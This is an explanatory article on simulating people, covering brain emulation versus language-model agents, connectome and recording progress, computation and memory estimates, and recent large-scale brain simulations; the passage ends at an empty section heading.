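# Running thousands of simulated people: computation, rendering and the difference from embodied life

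## What is a simulated person?

A simulated person is a computer process that represents a human being. It can be a software copy of a particular brain, detailed enough to act as that brain would, though nobody has built one of a human brain. It can also be a character whose words come from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from large amounts of human writing to predict what text comes next. Programmers can already put many such characters into a shared setting.

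Copying a brain into software, popularly known as "uploading", has long been a common idea in science fiction. The usual technical starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It proposed scanning a brain in fine detail and building a model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress in five species, from a millimetre-long worm to humans. Both works rely on a distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it.

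### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an emulator is software that reproduces the workings of another machine, such as a program that lets a laptop run games written for an old console. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. They use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them, at some chosen level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and add that an emulation behaves like its original "for the same underlying reasons".

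A footnote in the 2008 roadmap defines simulation and emulation formally. A brain in state x(t) at time t, receiving inputs I, moves to the state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and has output O(t) = g(x(t)), where f is its update rule and g its output function. A computer model has its own state X, update rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's when both start from nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, pairing each model state with a brain state makes F and f the same rule.

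Taken strictly, this standard would probably rule out emulating brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that meets it will drift away from the original, but will still behave in a way the original might have.

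Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would reach the memory trace or report that there is none. A diary captures very little of the information in a brain, and many different brains could have written the same pages. Schons, the leader of the 2025 project, expects in the plain-language companion *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a language model will match a person's word choices and preferences better with each addition of material. A better match in words does not show that the model works as the brain does.

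The diary thought experiment makes human memory look more reliable than it is, since people also invent childhood memories. A faithful emulation would keep the original person's false memories along with the true ones. It should be distinguished by making mistakes where that person would have.

By this standard a language-model agent, a simulated person whose words and choices come from a language model given a description, a memory or an interview, is a simulation. Schons made the same point to the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, in May 2026: language models are in a sense "brain simulators", since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. An emulated person is a simulated person whose mind is a brain emulation. (In "simulated person" the adjective has its loose everyday sense and covers both.)

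The border between the two is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales, among them the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included and the fineness of the time steps. Schons sets a lower bar for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation:

- a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons
- varied cell types, including cells other than neurons
- connections that grow and disappear as they do in living tissue
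- neurons modelled in several compartments each
- interacting chemical signalling systems with feedback
- time steps of a millisecond or so
- a virtual body

Nobody knows whether all of this is necessary, or whether it is enough, and each added level of detail sharply increases the computation needed. A model that includes all of it could still be a poor one, so its fidelity, meaning how much of the original's detail it reproduces and how accurately, has to be measured separately against a living brain.

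Sandberg and Bostrom also rank what an emulation might achieve. A "functional" emulation shows activity typical of a brain, such as the slow waves of sleep. A "species generic" one has the full human range of behaviour and learning but does not reproduce any particular person. An "individual" emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. They list three further achievements, which they mostly set aside as too poorly understood: filling a human social role, having subjective experience, and being the same person as the original. The first could involve a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell the two apart by their answers. A good enough language-model agent might also pass that test, because the judges see only outputs. Subjective experience is harder to settle, and much of the dispute is about functionalism, the view that a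 mind depends on how a system's states cause one another and not on what the system is made of.

### A mind, a body and a world

A brain model needs a body and surroundings before it can act as a person. Sandberg and Bostrom describe three programs running in a loop. The brain emulator computes successive states of brain activity and sends out motor signals. The body simulator turns those signals into muscle contractions or direct movements and tracks the body's internal condition. The environment simulator computes how the surroundings respond, and sensory signals travel back through the simulated body to the brain. For a simulated person, "rendering" means computing these sensory signals. A robot could replace the simulated body and world, but the all-software version is the relevant one for many people in a shared environment.

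For a short run, the simulated body and world can be crude, as long as they keep the brain emulation functioning. They matter more over longer periods. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work from the 1960s in which people deprived of sensation or movement appeared to develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

A language-model agent also needs a mind, a body and a world, but in a much simpler form. The language model, with any description and memories it receives, serves as the mind. A sentence such as "The character is tired and standing in the kitchen" can serve as both body and world, and there may be no sensory signals to render.

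How good the body and world have to be depends on the purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards, adequate and convincing. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act. A convincing body feels exactly or nearly like the original. An adequate world supplies enough input for the emulation to respond and for others to judge how well it is working, while a convincing world is hard or impossible for the person inside to tell from reality. In 2008, they thought game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life probably already met the adequate standard, at least for sight and sound.

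A simulated world can be convincing without being accurate in every detail, because people overlook large errors. In one experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, objects could change length by 20 percent without viewers noticing when their attention was elsewhere, and by 3 percent when they were looking. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a convincing world might be necessary only where the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals was at stake. A person might adapt to a merely adequate world, but would probably find it confining. This is a judgement that no one has been able to test on an emulated human. An adequate world may be enough for an hour-long laboratory trial, but it seems much less suitable for thousands of people who are supposed to live there.

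### Some terms from neuroscience and computing

A *neuron* is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends its own when the combined signals are strong enough. The human brain has more than 86 billion neurons, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*.

A *synapse* is the junction through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing chemicals across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Gawrylewski estimates that a human has about 100 trillion synapses. Synapses strengthen and weaken with activity, and neuroscientists widely regard this as a basis of learning and memory.

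A *spike* is an electrical pulse, lasting about a thousandth of a second, that a neuron sends down its fibre. Much of the brain's fast signalling consists of spikes.

A *connectome* is the map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. It shows which neurons connect to which, but gives much less information about how each neuron or synapse responds.

*FLOP/s*, or floating-point operations per second, is a measure of computing speed: the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps a machine performs each second on numbers with a fractional part. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) steps a second, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand times that.

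*Memory* is where the computer keeps the numbers it is working on. For a brain emulation, these include the properties and current state of every neuron and synapse, which the computer uses repeatedly as the model runs.

*Bandwidth* is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor or between chips. A model too large for one chip must constantly pass signals between chips, and slow links leave fast processors idle. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the main hardware limits for simulating brains the size of a mammal's to be memory and the links between chips, rather than processing speed.

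### How far scanning and recording have come

To emulate a particular brain, researchers need its wiring and some knowledge of how its neurons behave. To map the wiring, they fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. To learn how neurons behave, researchers record activity in a living brain with electrodes, or with a microscope and molecules that glow when neurons are active.

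Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons give most of the following figures. The last column shows the position in autumn 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Map at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded individually at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, map unfinished | 70–80% |
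| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | About 1% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 1–2% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Hundreds of neurons, effectively 0% |

In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of around 160,000 neurons that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. The Janelia research campus had unveiled a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system in October 2025, and it was formally published in September 2026. This map has 166,000 neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. The next targets are two small fish, according to Live Science's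 *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

Nobody has scanned a whole human brain at this resolution. The cubic millimetre in the table is less than a millionth of the organ, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Schons estimates that a scan of the whole brain would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate more than twice that. Tracing and checking a neuron costs about $100 in very small animals, down from some $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, a whole human brain would cost over $8 trillion. Schons expects better software to cut the cost of checking by people by a factor of 50 to 100 in the coming years, and thinks that at ten cents a neuron the total would be close to the cost of past scientific megaprojects.

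Recording is further behind, and the percentages in the table overstate its progress. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal, not even the worm, in which anyone had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish individual cells and spikes. The zebrafish figure comes from images taken about once a second, which is far too slow to catch individual spikes. Faster methods exist, but they cover fewer cells or run only for short periods. A laboratory can also take years over a piece of fixed tissue, but it has to observe a living brain while the brain is working. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

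A human emulation would probably have to rely on inference. Researchers would collect data on wiring and activity from the same pieces of tissue, train software to predict activity from wiring, and apply it to brains they can only scan. Schons describes a somewhat encouraging 2021 experiment on mouse cortex, in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength, but he still calls the general approach speculative and unproven.

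Even with a finished map of the fruit fly's brain, much of the work of simulating a fly remains. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected a model of a fly's brain with over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published code covered a brain model already described in 2024, and that the new part, the link to the body, was not yet public. After the male fly's connectome came out, hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in his title had been trained heavily on a single music track and made little use of what it "saw".

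Scientists cited by the Allen Institute think that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly could take three to eight years, and a human one probably a few decades. Those estimates deserve some caution, because the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons, has been available since 1986, and Schons concedes that even the digital worm "can't really crawl".

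## How much computation does one emulated brain need?

Even with a complete scan of a human brain, researchers would need a computer that could run the model. Estimates of the necessary speed range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's fine detail a model has to track.

The estimates below are for an emulated brain running at the speed of a living one, and they leave out simulating the body and the world. A slower computer could run the same model more slowly but would need just as much memory.

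### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one that John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop. Their first two levels treat the brain as a set of functional modules or connected regions, and the eleventh tracks quantum interactions. They give no processing estimate for those three. For the other eight, they estimate the following:

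| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small sections of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
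| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and velocity of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

(An ion channel is a protein pore that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane.)

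Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips built by the company xAI, at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic. In theory, one of those chips could run the population model. The electrophysiology level would take about a hundred such clusters, and the metabolome level about 100,000.

Each speed in the table is meant to be the product of three numbers: how many things the model tracks, how many operations each one needs per time step, and how many time steps there are in a second. For the spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, which makes 10¹⁵ connections. They allow 10 operations per connection and 1,000 steps a second:

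10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

They print 10¹⁸ and do not explain the difference, which may be an arithmetic slip. The printed total would be correct for 10¹⁴ connections, which is close to Gawrylewski's count of about 100 trillion synapses, so it could be more accurate than the numbers beside it. By their rule of thumb, a factor of ten delays affordable hardware by about five years. The memory figure does follow from its inputs, since 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each come to 8,000 terabytes.

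At the electrophysiology level, a modeller divides each neuron into compartments, short sections within which the voltage is roughly uniform. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about one compartment per synapse, or 10¹⁵ in all. They use 10⁴ steps a second, because ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, and 10³ operations per compartment:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOP/s

This matches the printed total only if the 10³ operations are for one time step. The table labels them as operations per *millisecond*, in which case each compartment needs 10⁶ operations a second and the total falls to 10²¹. The lower figure looks better supported. The standard description of a spike is the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for the currents through a neuron's ion channels. It needs 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, according to Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 comparison of neuron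 models, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce.

An appendix to the roadmap contains two more errors for the same kind of model. It gives a speed of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, apparently because nobody converted Izhikevich's figure from milliseconds to seconds. With the conversion, the speed is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The appendix also gives a memory of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but its inputs (10¹⁵ compartments with 14 one-byte values each) give 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range for storage, which makes the uncertainty about memory look far greater than it is.

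Going from spiking neurons to electrophysiology barely changes the memory required but multiplies the arithmetic by at least a hundred. Both rise steeply at the metabolome level, because the model must track about a hundred substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments. The figure for single molecules is huge mainly because they move so quickly that a simulation needs 10¹⁵ steps for each second of brain time. Simulations of this kind usually cover less than a microsecond, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

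In an informal poll, most participants at the 2007 workshop expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements of levels 8 and 9, until researchers learned what they could leave out. Levels 4 to 6 alone span 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when $1 million would buy enough speed for each level. If supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, a spiking network would be affordable in 2019 and an electrophysiological model in 2033. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates were 2042 and 2068. The supercomputer dates were too optimistic because they start from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million by the roadmap's own estimate. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the 2020s, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such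 a machine at $600 million.

### The cost of one second of brain time

The roadmap's method charges for every connection at every time step, even when no signal is passing through it. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, count the work differently. They begin with a time-driven simulation, in which the program moves forward in fixed steps and updates every neuron at each one. The cost of one second of brain time is roughly:

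c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

- N is the number of neurons.
- dt is the length of a time step in seconds, so N/dt is the number of neuron updates per second.
- c_U is the cost of updating one neuron once.
- F is the average number of spikes that a neuron sends per second.
- p is the average number of synapses per neuron.
- c_P is the cost of delivering one spike through one synapse.

The first term is for updating the neurons and the second is for passing spikes between them. Brette and colleagues use one spike per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps of 0.1 milliseconds as plausible values for the cortex. With 10¹¹ neurons, the program makes 10¹¹/10⁻⁴ = 10¹⁵ neuron updates and 1 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁵ spike deliveries each second. If updating a very simple neuron takes 5 operations and delivering a spike takes 1, the total is 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons,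 an update takes about 120 operations and the total rises to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for updating the neurons.

The figure of 6 × 10¹⁵ is more than a thousand times lower than the 10¹⁹ that follows from the roadmap's inputs for a spiking network. The reduction comes from a mathematical shortcut. If all the synapses onto a neuron respond to spikes by the same simple rule, and their effects fade at the same rate and add up, the program can keep one running total for the neuron instead of 10,000 separate values and get exactly the same result. The shortcut fails for synapses that saturate and for those with NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the neuron's voltage. NMDA receptors are common in the brain and play a part in learning, so a faithful emulation may need much of the computation that the shortcut avoids.

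An event-driven simulation does away with fixed steps. The program keeps a queue of coming events, jumps to the next one and updates only the neurons it affects. The cost per second becomes:

(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

Here c_S is the number of operations needed to work out when a neuron will next spike, and c_Q is the number needed to keep the queue in order. If together they add 10 operations to the 5 for an update, the same brain needs 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, more than twice as much as with fixed steps. The event-driven method needs less computation than fixed steps when neurons spike rarely. If they spike only once every ten seconds, it needs 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, compared with 5.1 × 10¹⁵ for the time-driven method.

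Zanichelli and colleagues expect larger savings, of a couple of orders of magnitude or more. They compare event-driven models with ones that update every *synapse* every 0.1 milliseconds, so that a synapse receiving one spike a second is updated 10,000 times in that second. An event-driven model skips most of those updates. But it needs a formula that gives a neuron's state at any later moment, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such solution. In their event-driven estimate for detailed neurons, the neurons still update at fixed steps and only the synapses are event-driven.

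Greater precision also requires more computation. Brette and colleagues simulated a network of 225 neurons several times with identical input, changing only the method or the length of the time step. In some runs, moments when most of the network fired together came late, failed to occur or occurred when they should not have. Shortening the step to 0.01 milliseconds reduces such errors but multiplies the first term of the time-driven formula by ten. The errors matter more in a network that learns, because whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on which of two spikes came first, and getting that order wrong once can change the network's later activity. Sandberg and Bostrom's less strict standard could allow an emulation to have errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

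### Two reference models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements of two specific models, which they call a "simplified lower-bound" and an "illustrative moderately complex" scenario.

The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, which gradually leaks away. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. Each spike that reaches a synapse produces a current that rises and then fades. This captures minimal spiking behaviour but ignores the neuron's shape and how its ion channels work.

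In the more complex scenario, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Zanichelli and colleagues think this is probably enough to capture computation in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Each synapse has a limited supply of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers, so the model can reproduce changes in a synapse's strength that last from milliseconds to seconds.

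Both scenarios omit long-term plasticity (lasting changes in synapses), so neither model could form new memories. They also omit glia, the brain's cells other than neurons, and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter the behaviour of whole circuits. The more complex scenario is therefore not an upper limit. A highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and the computation required would rise in proportion.

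On these assumptions, a single modern graphics chip (GPU) could run the brain of a worm or a fly. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain a very large one, though a system like Colossus could run it. A rough calculation suggests that the synapses in a human brain would take more computation than the neurons. If each neuron has five compartments and each compartment takes 1,200 operations per millisecond (Izhikevich's figure), 86 billion neurons need about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Updating 10¹⁴ synapses every 0.1 milliseconds means 10¹⁸ updates a second, each of which takes several operations. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues found far less research on how much computation it takes to model synapses than on how much it takes to model neurons.

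Zanichelli and colleagues count only the arithmetic in the model's equations, and they assume 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than those normally used in scientific computing. They also exclude the work of fitting the model to data from a real brain before it runs. They think this step could take a lot of computation, but found too little evidence to estimate how much.

### Why memory and communication are the bottleneck

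Processors have improved much faster than the hardware that supplies them with data. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with two supercomputers. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 41 teraFLOP/s (41 trillion operations a second) and had 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, a recent American machine, runs at 1.74 exaFLOP/s and has over 5,400 terabytes. Speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, so El Capitan has roughly one eightieth as much memory for each unit of speed as the Earth Simulator had.

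Data transfer speeds have also fallen behind processing speed. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for processing, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for the links.

This affects brain models more than many other programs, because they do so little arithmetic with each number they fetch. The roadmap's spiking network with 10¹⁴ synapses, for example, needs 800 terabytes of memory and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and El Capitan has enough of both. But the program has to read all 800 terabytes every millisecond, which means moving 800,000 terabytes a second. It performs only about ten operations on the eight bytes it reads for each synapse. A processor can finish those long before the next bytes arrive, so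 it has to wait for them.

Communication between chips adds a further delay, since a neuron's targets may be spread over thousands of chips. Engineers can add chips to divide up the arithmetic, but this doesn't remove the delay. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found memory bandwidth and the delay in the links were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it examined, from the simplest to those with many compartments.

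Andregg argued in a talk that estimates for brain emulation often leave out communication. He founded a company that builds optical computers, and it would benefit if he is right. He put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. In the worked example above, the brain makes 10¹⁵ spike deliveries a second. If each one travelled between chips as a separate 40-bit message, the network would carry 40 million gigabits a second and cost about $400 million. A sensible program would send each spike only once to each chip that holds a target neuron. If every neuron had targets on 1,000 chips, the cost would fall to about $40 million. Andregg thought that running a human brain might be easier than people assume, provided that a model of its circuits is enough.

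### Matching a brain's abilities

A different calculation gives a much lower figure. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing speed needed to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s was unlikely to be necessary. One chip in Colossus has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

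Matching what a brain can do may take far less computation than emulating it, because a program can get the same result in another way. A laptop can add two numbers in a single operation, but to emulate a pocket calculator adding them, it would have to simulate every step in the calculator's circuits.

Hans Moravec applied this reasoning to the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He worked out how many instructions a computer needs for comparable image processing and scaled the answer up to the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list his result as 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec's method makes the large assumption that the retina is typical of the brain. The estimate can be so low because his program has to detect the same features in an image as the retina does, but does not have to reproduce the cells that detect them.

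A program that met Carlsmith's standard could do a person's job without being a copy of anyone, so it could discard the individual details that an emulation must keep. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ therefore matches the roadmap's estimate for a population model only by coincidence. That model averages over groups of neurons, and Fiala thought an emulation would probably need at least a spiking network to capture what is specific to one brain.

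A computer as fast as Carlsmith's estimate of the brain would not guarantee a program with the brain's abilities. He notes that the machine would also need enough memory and bandwidth, and that someone would have to create the software. Training an AI system to do a task also takes much more computation than using it afterwards.

### Which level is enough?

Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour depends so little on small-scale details that a model can ignore them. For example, a model can emulate a computer's logic without following the electric currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so a model cannot ignore the small ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has scale separation or, if it does, at what level. If it does not, brain emulation in their sense is infeasible.

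There is some reason to hope that a brain can be emulated at a level of detail that needs little computation. Izhikevich designed a neuron model with only two changing variables that reproduces 21 features of real neurons' behaviour using 13 operations per millisecond. In his comparison, the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduces 19 features and uses 1,200 operations per millisecond. About 200 chemicals take part in changing the strength of synapses, but many of them may be back-ups for a few basic functions, and a model could perhaps replace them with simpler rules.

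Other evidence suggests that small details can matter. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Hormones and neuromodulators can change how a whole network behaves without changing its wiring. Lasting changes in synapses require changes in gene activity. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom did not know whether a model could reproduce all forms of learning without simulating these changes in gene activity.

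Researchers could run the same small brain at several levels of detail, starting with the most detailed model they can build and simplifying one part at a time until the results change noticeably. This would show which details the model can do without, but the detailed version might itself be wrong, so the comparison also has to include living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animal, in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Such combined datasets are still extremely rare. With them, researchers could switch off a neuron in the animal and in each version of the model, then check whether the model's response differs from the animal's by more than the animal's own responses vary between trials.

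If simple spiking neurons did as well as detailed ones, including over periods long enough for the animal to learn, the case for a human estimate of 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be much stronger. If learning failed whenever the researchers left out the chemistry, the requirement would be closer to 10²⁵. Mammalian neurons are larger than a worm's and have more complicated branches, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison in larger brains, and at least in pieces of mouse cortex, before relying on it for a person.

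## What have the largest brain simulations achieved?

Supercomputers can run networks with as many neurons as a human brain if each neuron is very simple. Two teams in China have done this, and a Japanese and American team has simulated the cortex of a mouse in much finer detail. None of these models copies a particular person's or animal's brain, because programs generated the connections between individual neurons from general rules. Only much smaller animals have whole-brain models with connections mapped from real brains, and the best-known attempts to give such a model a body involve the fruit fly.

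### One hundred trillion synapses

The largest of these models runs on CerebroSim, a simulator built mainly at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers joined by a fast network) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The run sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s. Each node has a theoretical peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s, so together they could reach:

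18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The simulation used about 1.1 percent of the available speed. This is typical of brain models, in which processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

Some of the waiting comes from the network. When a neuron spikes, the program has to notify every node that holds one of its targets, and the average message is only 357 bytes long. Network links approach full speed with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity if sent separately. CerebroSim bundles messages heading the same way. It also sends spikes early, while the processors are busy with other work. It can do this because the model includes the time spikes take to travel along nerve fibres, which averages 76 time steps.

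Memory access causes the rest of the waiting. When a spike arrives, a processor looks up the sending neuron's synapses and adds a small amount to the input of each target neuron. The targets are scattered through memory, so the processor often has to wait for the next one's data. Since CerebroSim hides most of its communication behind computation, scattered memory access is probably the main reason for the 1 percent.

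Adding machines speeds up a model only while each machine has enough computation to do. When Feng and colleagues spread a model of half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, its efficiency fell to 71 percent because the nodes had too little computing to do while data moved between them. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, saw a similar effect in a much smaller model, a patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons. It ran 22.7 times faster than living tissue on four chips that keep memory beside each processing core, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight.

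Feng and colleagues do not report how fast CerebroSim runs compared with a living brain. They give the computing time for the main part of their runs, 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, but not the length of brain activity simulated in that time. The relative speed can't be calculated from the figure of 24.44 petaFLOP/s either, because it counts operations per second of computer time, not simulated time.

The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simplest kind of spiking neuron, and drives them partly with random background input. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they think there is too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

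As a check on the model's behaviour, the paper plots the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, from a part of the cortex that handles touch. Firing was steady with "normal" settings and more irregular with "epilepsy" settings. The paper does not compare these patterns with recordings from a living brain, and it acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and signals from brain scans. The run is good evidence that a computer can hold and update a network of this size, but very little evidence that the network behaves like a brain.

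### Speed and detail in two other simulations

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, a simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. At the faster speed, simulating a day would take more than two months.

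The Digital Brain also uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses. A neuron in its cortex receives 1,000 connections on average, although Lu and colleagues note that a neuron in a human brain can have as many as 10,000. In the cerebellum, which contains most of the model's neurons, the average is 100. These averages give a total of about 24 trillion connections, which is half the published figure, possibly because that figure counts two types of receptor for each connection. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware, or roughly 126,000 of the same chips.

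Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of their one-millisecond time steps. Compared with steps a thousand times shorter, the neurons' voltages were off by around 5 percent over one second of brain time, and the errors tend to grow in longer runs. They considered this acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. A simulated person would have to run for years, and nobody has shown that such errors would stay harmless for that long.

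The mouse simulation is much smaller and more detailed. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and modeled the cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds. The project page of Neulite, the program that simulated the neurons, describes them as "perisomatic" models. In these models, the active ion channels are around the cell body and the branches respond passively, so the neurons are still simpler than real ones.

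| | CerebroSim | Digital Brain | Mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion | 9 million |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion |
| Detail of each neuron | A single point | A single point | Hundreds of compartments |
| Hardware | 18,432 nodes | 14,012 graphics chips | 145,728 nodes |
| Computing time per second of brain time | Not reported | 65 to 119 seconds | Up to 32 seconds |
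| Lasting changes in synapses | No | No | No |

The extra detail takes a lot of hardware. Fugaku simulated about 62 neurons on each node, while LineShine simulated about 4.7 million. The comparison is rough because LineShine's nodes are newer and faster. The Fugaku simulation also used little of the machine's arithmetic capacity. Feng and colleagues put its speed at about 7 petaFLOP/s, less than 2 percent of the 442 petaFLOP/s that GeekWire gives for the whole machine.

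Arkhipov thinks a model of an entire macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he warned that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong. The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. He said much better models would need far more data than researchers have.

### Why none of these models is a person

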